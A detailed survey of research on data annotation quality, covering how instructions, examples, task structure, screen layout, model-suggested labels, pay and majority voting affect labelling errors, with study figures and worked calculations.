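Suppose the reference outline of a pair of forceps covers 100 pixels, the annotator's covers 80, and 72 pixels lie inside both. The score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.8. Scores range from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Rädsch and colleagues called a score of 0 a severe error because it means the annotator missed the instrument or outlined something else.

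Longer text instructions did not significantly reduce severe errors. The number rose by 0.4% at the median provider, with changes ranging from a 31.7% fall to a 14.8% rise. Instructions with pictures led to fewer severe errors than the extended text at all five providers, with a median reduction of 33.9%.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between annotators and between images. The odds of a severe error (the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one) were 0.37 times as high with pictures as with the minimal text, with a plausible range of 0.28 to 0.50. If an annotator had a 30% chance of a severe error on some image with the minimal text, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With pictures, the odds would fall to 0.43 × 0.37, or about 0.16, which is a chance of about 14%.

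Pictures made no significant difference to how accurately annotators outlined an instrument once they had found it. The pictures apparently taught people what to look for rather than how to outline it. Most of the improvement came on the difficult images.

The experiment can't quite show that pictures work and words don't, because the third version also had more than twice as many words as the second and covered rare cases that the second left out. A fourth version, with the extra text but no pictures, would have separated the effect of the pictures from that of the text. The extra words alone are an unlikely explanation, since going from 168 to 446 words had achieved nothing, but the rare cases may well have contributed. The team also used the three versions in the same order everywhere, with the pictures last, so that people meant to have worse instructions wouldn't see better ones. The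 whole experiment used one kind of image.

### Annotation companies compared with the crowd

Results differed more between providers than between instructions. With the minimal text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the Mechanical Turk workers made 549, each on 936 labelled images. The median Dice score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the crowd. Across all three versions of the instructions, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowd worker's.

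Each crowd worker had an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 5,000 accepted tasks, a stricter requirement than most requesters set. Pictures reduced their severe errors by only 13.6%, compared with 34.4% at the median company. However, their median Dice score rose by 20.0%, while the companies' score, which was already high, rose by 1.7%.

The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because each professional labelled 72 images and each crowd worker only four, which gave the professionals far more time to get used to the task. The two groups also used different drawing software. The annotation firm understand.ai supplied the labels, paid for part of the work and had employed Rädsch. Such a firm benefits from a finding that annotation companies outperform crowd workers. It has less to gain from the finding about pictures, which implies that customers should do more work themselves. Mechanical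 Turk has since closed, and the result may not carry over to platforms that train or select their workers differently.

Improving the instructions still seems the best use of effort for a requester who has already hired a company. *Quality Assured* (2024), a later imaging study, found that better instructions with pictures improved labels more than the companies' own quality checks did.

### Changing the definition, or only its length

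A newer experiment with text supports the finding on length. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four kinds of bias, such as gender bias or bias in the language. Each person rated six of 300 articles on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers wrote three definitions of each kind of bias, based on different academic ideas of it, and each definition had a short and a long version. They assigned the versions at random.

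Three groups rated "linguistic bias" using different definitions. One group was told to look for slanted word choice, another for grammar that shifts attention away from whoever acted, and the third for demeaning labels. Their average ratings were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97, respectively, so the choice of definition moved the result by about 0.8 of a point, although all three groups believed they were rating the same thing. For the other kinds of bias, it moved ratings by 0.34 of a point or less. The length of the definition affected ratings only for linguistic bias, where the long versions raised them by about a quarter of a point.

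The long versions explained the same idea more fully but contained no borderline cases or examples of what doesn't count. The experiment suggests that a requester gains little from a longer explanation of the same idea, but it didn't test whether adding such cases and examples helps.

For three of the four kinds of bias, the definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, where requesters most need the instructions to guide annotators.

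People rated all 24 texts as about equally clear. Annotators may therefore tell a requester that they understood the instructions even when the definition led them to look for something the requester didn't intend. Agreement between people with the same definition was also low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 overall and only 0.11 for gender bias), so even a well-chosen definition left a lot open to interpretation.

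Wessel and colleagues gave the same definitions to four language models, and the wording affected nearly all of the models' ratings more than it affected people's. A requester who replaces annotators with a model therefore still has to get the definition right.

### FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL

The ambiguous cases that instructions need to settle are hard to foresee. Traditional annotation projects find them by having a small trusted team label some data, discuss the disagreements, amend the guide and start again. That works but takes time, and crowd work rarely allows such discussion. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) presents a cheaper version called FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL and tests it on Mechanical Turk with questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?"

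In the FIND stage, workers read the draft instructions and search the web for a picture whose correct label is unclear. They upload it with a short tag that names the problem, such as "toy dog". Nobody labels any real data yet. The requester supplies one ambiguous picture as an example.

In the RESOLVE stage, the requester clicks on the useful pictures and marks each one as a yes or a no, without having to rewrite the text.

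In the LABEL stage, software adds those decisions to the instructions as examples, starting with what annotators should select, followed by what they shouldn't. New workers then label a sample of the data. If the labels are good enough, the requester continues with the rest of the data. If not, the requester repeats the first two stages.

The FIND task was itself ambiguous. In early trials, some workers searched for "ambiguous image" and sent back general optical puzzles. Others found cases that the researchers hadn't thought of. One worker sent a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which is also a term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter, which the researchers at first mistook for spam.

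Showing workers what others had already found seemed to help. With 15 workers in each group, 93% of the pictures were valid when workers could see earlier ones, and 60% when they couldn't. The share that was both new and useful was 33% when workers could see earlier pictures and 27% when they couldn't, a difference of one picture.

Pradhan and colleagues measured the effect on labels using 40 images and three questions. Each question had two possible meanings, and the researchers decided in advance which one the requester wanted. They compared five designs, with nine workers for each. The figures are the percentage of labels that matched the requester's meaning, and the averages are simple means of the six tasks.

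| Examples in the instructions | Dog: real dogs | Dog: wolves and foxes too | Fake dog: similar animals | Fake dog: models and cartoons | Toy dog: small breeds | Toy dog: children's toys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 70.1 | 47.8 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.4 |
| Random pictures | 83.0 | 66.4 | 59.0 | 85.5 | 78.7 | 96.0 | 78.1 |
| Ambiguous pictures | 88.0 | 89.5 | 68.5 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 93.5 | 85.8 |
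| Tags for ambiguous cases | 91.0 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| Ambiguous pictures and tags | 91.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 88.6 |

Ambiguous examples worked better than random ones in most tasks, and the gain was largest where the requester wanted something unexpected. When "dog" was supposed to include wolves and foxes, random examples gave slightly worse results than no examples. Even the majority vote of nine workers was usually wrong on the ambiguous images in that task when they were given random examples.

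Workers also applied the decisions to cases they hadn't seen. After learning that a robot dog didn't count, they correctly rejected stuffed toys in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with 22% with random examples. Wolves and foxes remained difficult. Accuracy reached 74% with tags but only 44% with pictures, probably because many people can't tell a wolf from a dog in a photograph even when they know the rule.

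Tags alone did better than pictures alone in all six tasks, which seems to contradict the surgical experiment. This is probably because everyone knows what a statue of a dog looks like, so "statue: no" covers every statue, while a picture shows just one. An untrained annotator learns much less from the name of an unfamiliar surgical instrument. A requester who is unsure whether annotators will know what the tags mean can provide both tags and pictures, which on these figures reduces accuracy only slightly.

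The gains are probably near the upper end of what a requester could expect. Pradhan and colleagues chose questions with built-in double meanings, drew many of the test images from the kinds of ambiguity that workers had found, and acted as the requester themselves. They didn't test how well a requester would do after spending half an hour thinking up difficult cases, so the study can't show how much the crowd's search adds beyond that.

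### Examples that annotators copy

Examples can also narrow what annotators produce. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them built from questions that crowd workers wrote. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed a single pattern, such as opening with "How long". About 60% of the questions that workers wrote followed the same pattern. In one dataset, roughly 36% of the examples asked for a name in similar words, and so did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

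The match might only mean that these are the natural questions to ask. To check, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions for two of the datasets, using instructions with and without examples. For the first dataset, 68% of the questions used the main pattern with examples and 38% without them. For the second, the shares were 32% and 8%. The sample is small, but the pattern was more common with examples in both datasets. The 38% without examples suggests that part of the pattern was natural.

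Parmar and colleagues call this instruction bias. It can make a model look better than it is, because the test questions follow the pattern too. When trained on the full data, smaller models scored about 7% lower on questions that didn't follow the pattern, and larger models scored about 3% lower.

These were writing tasks, where copying an example is easy and saves time. An annotator who draws boxes can't copy in the same way, but might match new images to the look of an example and forget the rule behind it. The dog experiment offers weak evidence of this. On one group of unusual images that no example covered, accuracy was 89% without examples and 76% with ambiguous pictures as examples, but there were so few labels that the difference could easily be due to chance.

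Parmar and colleagues recommend giving many varied examples, or showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool. Random selection suits writing tasks better than labelling, because annotators who have to apply the same boundary all need the examples that define it, and only the setting of those examples should vary. More examples don't prevent copying by themselves, since some of the datasets with the strongest copying used more examples than most.

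### Misreadings that survive a guide and a video

Some annotators misunderstand a task even when the instructions are good. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) compared the labels that students, crowd workers, a language model and an expert gave to 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler of two tasks, annotators decided which of five subjects, such as food, service or price, the reviewer was judging in a sentence, and whether the judgement was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Students and crowd workers received written guidelines with examples and a short video.

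Two students nevertheless labelled every subject in every sentence. If a review mentioned only the food and the service, they marked the price and the atmosphere as neutral, when they should have left them blank. Three students labelled each batch of 200 sentences, and the team measured their agreement on a scale where 100 means that two people gave the same labels. The score was between 82 and 85 in three batches, and 51 and 52 in the other two.

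By the definitions of Harvey and colleagues, this could be an annotator's error or an ambiguity in the guide. "Neutral" is a reasonable label for the price if the reviewer has no complaint about it. Donhauser and colleagues accept that parts of their guidelines must have remained ambiguous. They added a warning for the crowd workers, whose agreement ranged from 67 to 85, but they had no group without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

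The mistake did surprisingly little damage to models trained on the labels. For each model tested on this task, scores with the best and worst sources of labels differed by no more than about a point and a half. The researchers used the majority label from the three students, so if only one student misunderstood the task in each affected batch, as the scores suggest, the other two would have outvoted that student.

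The second task was harder because annotators also had to mark the exact words that named the subject. The instructions worked much less well for the crowd on this task. Agreement was 32 among the crowd workers and 51 among the students. Crowd workers often marked whole chunks of a sentence or split one phrase into several labels. One of the models scored 65.5 when trained on the crowd's labels, 66.2 on the language model's, 69.3 on the students' and 71.5 on the expert's.

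The two experts who prepared the reference labels for this task discussed their disagreements after each batch and amended the guide. Their agreement rose from 63 to 77 by the fifth batch. Practice may explain part of the rise, and the study didn't test the guide separately. Crowd workers who read only the finished guide take no part in these discussions and revisions.

Repeated runs of the language model agreed with one another almost perfectly on the simpler task, at 97. This agreement is weak evidence that the model interpreted the instructions correctly, since a model that misinterprets a rule will tend to do so every time.

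### Disagreement worth keeping

In all these experiments, a label counts as an error if it departs from the requester's meaning, which is the wrong standard for some tasks. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) uses Röttger and colleagues' 2022 distinction between prescriptive tasks, which ask every annotator to apply the requester's definition, and descriptive tasks, which ask for each annotator's own reading. Detailed rules can ruin a descriptive task, because an annotator who knows why a remark is threatening may dismiss that knowledge as bias.

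Munir and colleagues tested personal reflection instead of a rulebook. Before rating posts about immigration, religion or gender, 60 people talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the subject and received a short written summary of what they had said. Another 44 rated the posts without this conversation. The posts contained no slurs or open threats, and the researchers had written them so that people from the targeted group might read them differently.

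Annotators who reflected first rated the posts as more harmful than those who did not (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and called more of them clearly harmful (17.3% against 9.5%). They also agreed with one another less, with an alpha of 0.066 against 0.111, though both figures are close to chance. A requester who judged the labels by agreement would have preferred those from the group that did not reflect first.

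Munir and colleagues changed both the ratings and the agreement without changing the question or the posts. Their study doesn't prove that rules suppress valid readings, because neither group had to apply a strict definition. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm, though a shared guess should have raised agreement, not lowered it.

A requester therefore has to decide which kind of task it is before writing the instructions. A driving dataset is nearly always prescriptive, because the developer needs all annotators to give the same answer to whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian, regardless of their personal views.

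### Rewriting an instruction about a scooter

Suppose a requester writes, "Draw a box around every pedestrian, but not around people on scooters." Most annotators would probably say they understood this instruction, but following it leaves people on scooters unlabelled, and a car has to avoid them too.

The rule for cyclists, which counts anyone with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian, doesn't work here. People ride a kick scooter by pushing against the road, so the same rider would change from "rider" to "pedestrian" and back with every push. The requester could look at the deck instead, the flat board on which the rider stands:

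- "Scooter" means a stand-up scooter with a deck, with or without a motor. For mopeds and mobility scooters, choose "other vehicle user".
- If the person has at least one foot on the deck, choose "scooter rider", even if the scooter is standing still.
- If the person has both feet on the ground, choose "pedestrian", even if he or she is pushing or carrying a scooter.
- If you can't see the feet, check the frames before and after. If you still can't tell, choose "person, unsure".
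- Draw one box for each person. Include your estimate of any hidden part of the body, and leave the scooter out.

| Case | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A rider pushes off with one foot on the road | No box, or "pedestrian" for anyone who applies the cyclist rule | Scooter rider |
| A woman waits at a crossing with one foot on the deck | Unclear | Scooter rider |
| A man walks beside his scooter | Unclear | Pedestrian, with the scooter outside the box |
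| Two children share one deck | No boxes | Two scooter riders, one box each |
| A parked car hides the person's feet | A guess | Check other frames, then "person, unsure" |
| Someone drives a mobility scooter | Probably no box | Other vehicle user |

The new text is much longer, but nearly all of the added words explain how to label a specific case. The requester should add pictures from both sides of the boundary, such as a rider mid-push and a man walking his scooter. The pictures should show adults and children, by day and at night, so that annotators don't conclude that the label applies only to young men in daylight.

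Some of these decisions are arbitrary. The woman at the crossing counts as a rider here, while a cyclist with one foot down at the same crossing counts as a pedestrian. A requester who cares more about treating the two alike than about keeping labels stable from frame to frame might choose differently.

Nobody has tested this wording, and it surely has gaps. Before paying for thousands of labels, the requester could give the draft to a few annotators and ask them to find pictures it doesn't cover. They might find one of a child sitting on the deck with both feet in the air.

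## How task structure, training, screen design and pay affect errors

After settling the instructions, a requester has to decide how much of the job each annotator does, who may do it, what the screen looks like and how to pay. Any of these choices can change the labels, even if every annotator reads the same instructions.

### Splitting the work into small steps

An annotator who labels a street scene alone has to find every object, draw a box around it and name it. Each object they find creates more work, which gives them a reason to stop looking. A requester can remove that reason by giving the three jobs to different people.

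Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, used this approach to relabel four well-known image datasets:

1. Annotators search for one class at a time, such as pedestrians, and click once on everything that might belong to it, including doubtful and half-hidden objects. The search runs three times, and each time the annotator sees the earlier points and adds any that are missing.
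2. An annotator sees a single point and draws a tight box around the object there. A second annotator repeats the task to catch gaps and correct poor boxes.
3. At least 11 annotators choose a class for the box or answer "can't solve". The team keeps the split of votes, so an object can be 70% pedestrian and 30% rider. Ambiguous objects get 11 more votes.

The share of objects without a label fell by half or more in all four datasets. This doesn't prove that splitting the task caused the drop, because the team also collected far more work per object than most projects do and told annotators to click when in doubt. A fair test would give the same number of annotators the whole task at once.

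The first step matters most because nobody searches for missing objects after it. Later annotators also have less context. The person who scans the whole street may notice the shoe of a man on a bicycle behind a parked car, but can pass on only a point. The voters then judge a box without knowing what the first annotator saw. Because annotators search for one class at a time, the man could also be marked twice, once as a pedestrian and once as a rider. An annotator who judges one box at a time can't notice this, so the team had experts check overlapping boxes for duplicates.

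### Training and entry tests

Training is meant to improve annotators, while an entry test selects among them. The cheapest entry test is a short quiz on the definitions or a few sample items. For *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), crowd workers had to judge whether each of seven sentences contained an error, and could get at most one wrong. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. Even so, most workers in the open round that followed were careless, probably because they concentrated on the test and then hurried through the paid work. Similarly, *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) required a tutorial and a quiz on three stories, but its researchers kept checking afterwards and had to replace about 360 responses.

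Practice with feedback can correct a misreading that a quiz would only detect. *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) ran three short practice rounds, commented on each person's work and checked in the next round whether the person had acted on the comments. Those who had done so then watched a 25-minute tutorial and did three more rounds on the full task. The project paid for all this practice and ended up with eight annotators for 1,000 items. Such feedback might have helped the students who labelled every subject in every restaurant review, but it takes a lot of the requester's time.

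A stricter test keeps only people who already label as the experts do. *RiskCueBench* (2026) had candidates label 50 videos and required more than 98% agreement with experts on the categories, which left seven annotators. If each video had one category label, a single disagreement meant failing. Someone who agrees with the experts on 98% of videos in the long run would pass only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Strict selection also takes many candidates. *ACORN* (2024) tested 700 people, admitted 201 to trial rounds and kept 28.

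None of these projects compared its annotators with a group that had skipped the training or the test, so nobody knows how many errors the training and test prevented. The closest measurement is of the effect of previous annotation experience. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people whether building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. Those with experience were about 2 percentage points more accurate, while clear rules raised accuracy by about 12 points.

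Like rejecting minority answers, a strict test can also hide an unclear rule, because it keeps only people who interpret the rule as the experts do.

### The same tweets on five different screens

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether screen layout changes labels. 917 crowd workers in the United States labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. A tweet could contain both. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts, and three workers labelled each tweet in each layout. The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each layout.

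| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
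| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Accuracy here is the share of tweets the model classified correctly, calculated separately for tweets with and without the label and then averaged.

The single screen produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. It is probably the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied, or seeing the options together may have led them to treat the two categories as mutually exclusive. When annotators went through all the tweets twice, once for each question, they said "yes" less often to whichever question came second, possibly because they were tired.

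Layout changed the share of labels by about 7 points and the models' accuracy by 2 or 3. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, cited by Kern and colleagues, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The size of these effects evidently varies.

These results show that layout matters, but not which layout gives the fewest errors, because the tweets had no reference labels. The researchers scored the models against the combined labels from all five layouts, four of which used separate screens. A model trained on the single-screen labels could score poorly just because those labels differed from the others. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best and suggest using several in one project, so that one screen's quirks don't affect every label. They didn't test images, and layout may matter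 less for drawing a box than for judging an insult.

Some task designs ask more questions after one answer than after another. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators had to answer two more questions about a comment if they marked it as hateful, but none if they marked it as not hateful. This rewards annotators for missing hate speech, much as surveys with follow-up questions reward respondents for answering "no". A requester can avoid the problem by first asking whether each comment is hateful and putting the follow-up questions in a separate task.

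### Labels filled in by a model

Annotators increasingly confirm or correct labels that a model suggests. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that this can save time and money, but that people accept suggestions too readily. Some studies that reported good results had measured quality by how well annotators agreed, and a shared suggestion would raise agreement even if it was wrong.

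Penquitt and colleagues measured this bias by comparing votes cast by people who could see which class the first annotator had been searching for with a small set cast without that hint. The hint drew votes towards that class in one dataset of everyday scenes and for kitchen objects in another, but had little or no effect in the driving dataset KITTI. People probably rely on a suggestion mainly when they are unsure what the picture shows. A statistical correction removed up to about half of the bias.

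In a larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's answer, though the researchers had planted the errors. Half of the annotators had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect".

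Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. That difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of the study, stress the wrong figures that slipped through. Whether the extra typing does harm depends on the quality of the suggestions:

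accuracy = 1 − eU − (1 − e)O

Here e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, U is the share of wrong ones that annotators accept, and O is the share of right ones they reject. In the experiment e was 4/7, far higher than most requesters would tolerate. If typing raised U from 30% to 35% and lowered O from 30% to 25%, accuracy would rise from 70% to 74% when 10% of suggestions are wrong, but fall from 70% to 66% when 90% are wrong.

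Whether annotators caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the typing. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. People who check a model's labels are therefore likely to miss many cases where the model has misapplied a rule. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no difference, so early correct suggestions didn't seem to make people careless, at least over ten tables.

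Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results can't show how people would have done without them. Requesters can find out for their own data by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of items.

### The order and mix of items

Giving each annotator a different random order doesn't remove the influence of earlier items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next seemed less subjective than it otherwise might have. Since the annotators all had different orders, this effect probably added to their disagreements.

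An annotator's standards can also shift from one day to another. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. Among papers from 2026, one annotator called 5.6% of examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, though their rate was steady within each batch. Papers of all kinds appeared in random order, so the shift affected them alike. Comparisons between groups of papers are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

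Random order doesn't help with rare classes, which people tend to overlook because they seldom see them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it when people screen airport baggage and read medical scans. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied it with pictures of white blood cells, some of them cancerous cells called blasts. When only one cell in ten was a blast, students missed 51% of the blasts.

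The team then ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where annotators compete for small prizes by labelling medical data. Blasts made up 20% of the cells that needed labels. A third of the pictures had known answers, and annotators got feedback on those. For some annotators 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts, and for others 50% did. Blasts therefore made up about 30% of all the pictures the second group saw.

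When 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts, annotators missed 35% to 40% of blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of healthy cells. When 50% did, annotators missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, and so did models trained on their labels. Raising the share costs almost nothing, because the requester only has to choose different feedback pictures. It is worthwhile when a miss is worse than a false alarm, as with cancer, but not when the false alarms would overwhelm whoever has to follow them up.

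Some annotators gave a probability on a slider instead of answering yes or no. When the researchers combined nine people's answers and used 20% blasts for feedback, sliders led to fewer misses, probably because one very confident person could outweigh several who were slightly doubtful. The combined estimates were still too low for blasts, so the team corrected them with

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

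where p is the crowd's estimate, f is the corrected one, and the feedback pictures determine α and β. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an estimate of 35% becomes 59%, and the cell counts as a blast. After correction, the crowd missed about 9% of blasts, against 28% with yes-or-no answers, and raised false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells. But correcting each person's answers without then correcting the crowd's made the misses worse. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, a medical annotation company, and the experiment covered only one kind of picture.

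### Pay, time limits and rejected work

Most of the studies in Beck's review found that higher pay increases the amount of work done without making it more accurate, although it should reduce errors if annotators are capable of better work but have no reason to bother. Beck also points out that annotators earn more by working fast when paid per task and by working slowly when paid by the hour, and that neither method guarantees careful work.

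Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results. In the experiment on building entrances, Laux and colleagues paid everyone £4.50 and offered about half of them another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. People offered the bonus were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the others, and spent 27% longer on each picture.

The bonus made a significant difference only for annotators with clear rules, who reached 86.7% with it, probably because annotators can't work out what the requester means by "barrier-free" through effort alone. But the comparison overstates the benefit of clear rules, because a researcher set the reference labels according to those rules. They required a ramp to have a handrail, so annotators whose instructions didn't mention handrails lost marks for not applying that requirement.

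In the emissions experiment, a bonus had no effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered 75 pence to the most accurate 10% of annotators, an average of 7.5 pence per annotator. In the other experiment, an annotator who was right 80% of the time would have had about a two-in-three chance of winning the £3. The difference between the offers could explain the different results, but so could the tasks. Some of the emissions tables were so difficult that trying harder may not have helped.

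Deadlines and minimum times are both common, but there is little evidence about either. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) used a time lock on its labelling screen to discourage hasty answers. Such a lock stops people from clicking straight through but doesn't ensure that they read the material. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between an annotator's total time and accuracy, though slower annotators were somewhat more accurate once the analysis adjusted for age and other differences. None of these experiments tested a tight limit like the 90 seconds that Brazilian workers had to check a post for Meta.

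Rejecting bad work protects the requester's budget, but by the time many submissions have been rejected, it may be too late to improve the labels cheaply. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%), mostly because the written explanations were meaningless or obviously copied. All the workers had approval rates of at least 97%. They had six minutes for each item but took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, and 3 minutes on accepted work. Rejected submissions must therefore have taken about 1 minute 40 seconds on average, so the time limit didn't cause the hurry.

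### Ten images a second

Fear of having their work rejected can also make annotators too careful. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) argued that crowd workers examined even easy pictures slowly because a mistake could cost them their pay. The researchers designed a task in which mistakes were inevitable and told workers to expect them.

Workers watched a stream of 100 pictures, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a target such as a dog. People take nearly 0.4 seconds to react, so the dog had usually gone by the time they pressed the key, and one worker's key presses indicated the right picture only roughly. But each worker saw the pictures in a different random order, so different pictures came before and after the dog each time. Software spread each key press over the pictures shown shortly before it, added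 up the results from five workers and chose the pictures with the highest scores.

The team compared the fast stream with the usual method, a majority vote of three people working at their own pace, on 10,000 pictures. Precision, the share of chosen pictures that were correct, was 97% with both methods. Recall, the share of correct pictures that were found, was 81% with the fast stream and 96% with the usual method. The fast stream took a total of half a second of viewing per picture, compared with 5.1 seconds of work for the usual method. In a test with ten workers per picture, the fast stream's recall rose to 96%, and it was still about five times as fast.

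Each judgement was much less reliable, but the design was better for its purpose. A requester collecting dog pictures from the web can make up for missed ones by looking through more pictures, whereas wrong ones would spoil the collection. The errors were also largely random, so showing the pictures repeatedly and in different orders could cancel them out.

The saving was probably less than tenfold in practice, because the figure excludes the time for instructions and the countdown before each stream. The team paid 17 cents a stream, which covers about 100 seconds at its stated wage of $6 an hour, while the pictures took ten seconds. A survey of 200 workers found no significant difference in how demanding the two methods felt, though the sample might have been too small to detect a modest one.

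The method also fails on some tasks. Recall was 94% for dogs but only 74% for people eating breakfast, a scene that can look very different from one picture to the next. When workers had to press the key for pictures without a dog, recall fell to 31%, because they had to search the whole picture to be sure. Many of the missed pictures were unusual examples of their class, and a model trained on the rest would learn mainly from typical ones. The method would therefore be a bad way to label pedestrians for a self-driving car, which has to recognise unusual ones too.

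### The choices compared

Most of these experiments cover a single kind of task, so even good evidence may not carry over to another.

| Design choice | Errors it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for finding, boxing and naming | Missed objects | Moderate: large gains, but with much more labour | High; later annotators lose context |
| Short entry quiz | Unread instructions, guessing | Weak: no comparison group | Low; people may stop taking care afterwards |
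| Practice with feedback | Misread rules | Weak: no comparison group | High in the requester's time |
| Strict entry test | Lack of skill | Weak: no comparison group | High; can hide an unclear rule |
| Several screen layouts | Shared bias from one screen | Good that layout changes labels; untested as a remedy | Low |
| Different random order for each annotator | Shared order effects | Moderate | Low; doesn't help with rare classes |
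| More rare cases in the feedback | Missed rare cases | Good for one medical task | Very low; more false alarms |
| Probability answers with correction | Missed rare cases | Good for one medical task | Low; needs reference labels |
| Labels filled in by a model | Few; its main purpose is to save time | Good that people miss errors in the suggestions | Saves labour; can spread shared errors |
| Accuracy bonus | Lack of effort | Mixed | Moderate; little use without clear rules |
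| Time locks and rejection | Careless or dishonest work | Weak | Low for the requester; annotators can lose pay |
| Rapid labelling | None; accepts misses in return for speed | Good for simple yes-or-no tasks | Very low; misses unusual cases |

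## How repeated labels and test questions catch errors, and what they miss

Some labels are wrong even when the instructions are good and the screen is well designed. According to *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), the most common way to catch these errors is to have several people label the same item and keep the majority answer.

### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake on an item doesn't make the next person's more likely. Three annotators produce the right majority if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%. For any odd number n of annotators who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

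P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. With five annotators, P is 94.2%.

Voting can also make labels less accurate. Liao and colleagues prove that extra votes reduce errors only if each annotator is wrong less than half the time. Suppose most annotators misread the rule for a tenth of the items, such as cyclists with one foot on the ground, and only 30% label each of these correctly. Adding votes then makes the majority label for those items more likely to be wrong.

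| Votes per item | Ordinary items right | Misread items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 86.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 89.7% |
| 19 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 90.2% |

Beyond 19 votes, overall accuracy falls back towards 90%, because the majority gets even fewer of the misread items right by chance. Voting corrects scattered mistakes but not those caused by an unclear task. If the requester clarified the rule so that annotators did as well on these items as on the rest, five votes would give 94.2% accuracy, more than any number of votes can give under the old rule.

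Labelling guidelines can easily leave gaps. An example guideline in *Minority Reports* defines pedestrians as people with both feet on the ground and motorcyclists as people with both feet on the vehicle. A motorcyclist who puts one foot down at a red light fits neither definition, so annotators would have to choose whichever label seemed more natural.

Extra votes also add nothing when they all repeat one source's answer, as when annotators consult the same chatbot or one person answers through several accounts. If that source is right 80% of the time, the majority of five such votes is also right 80% of the time.

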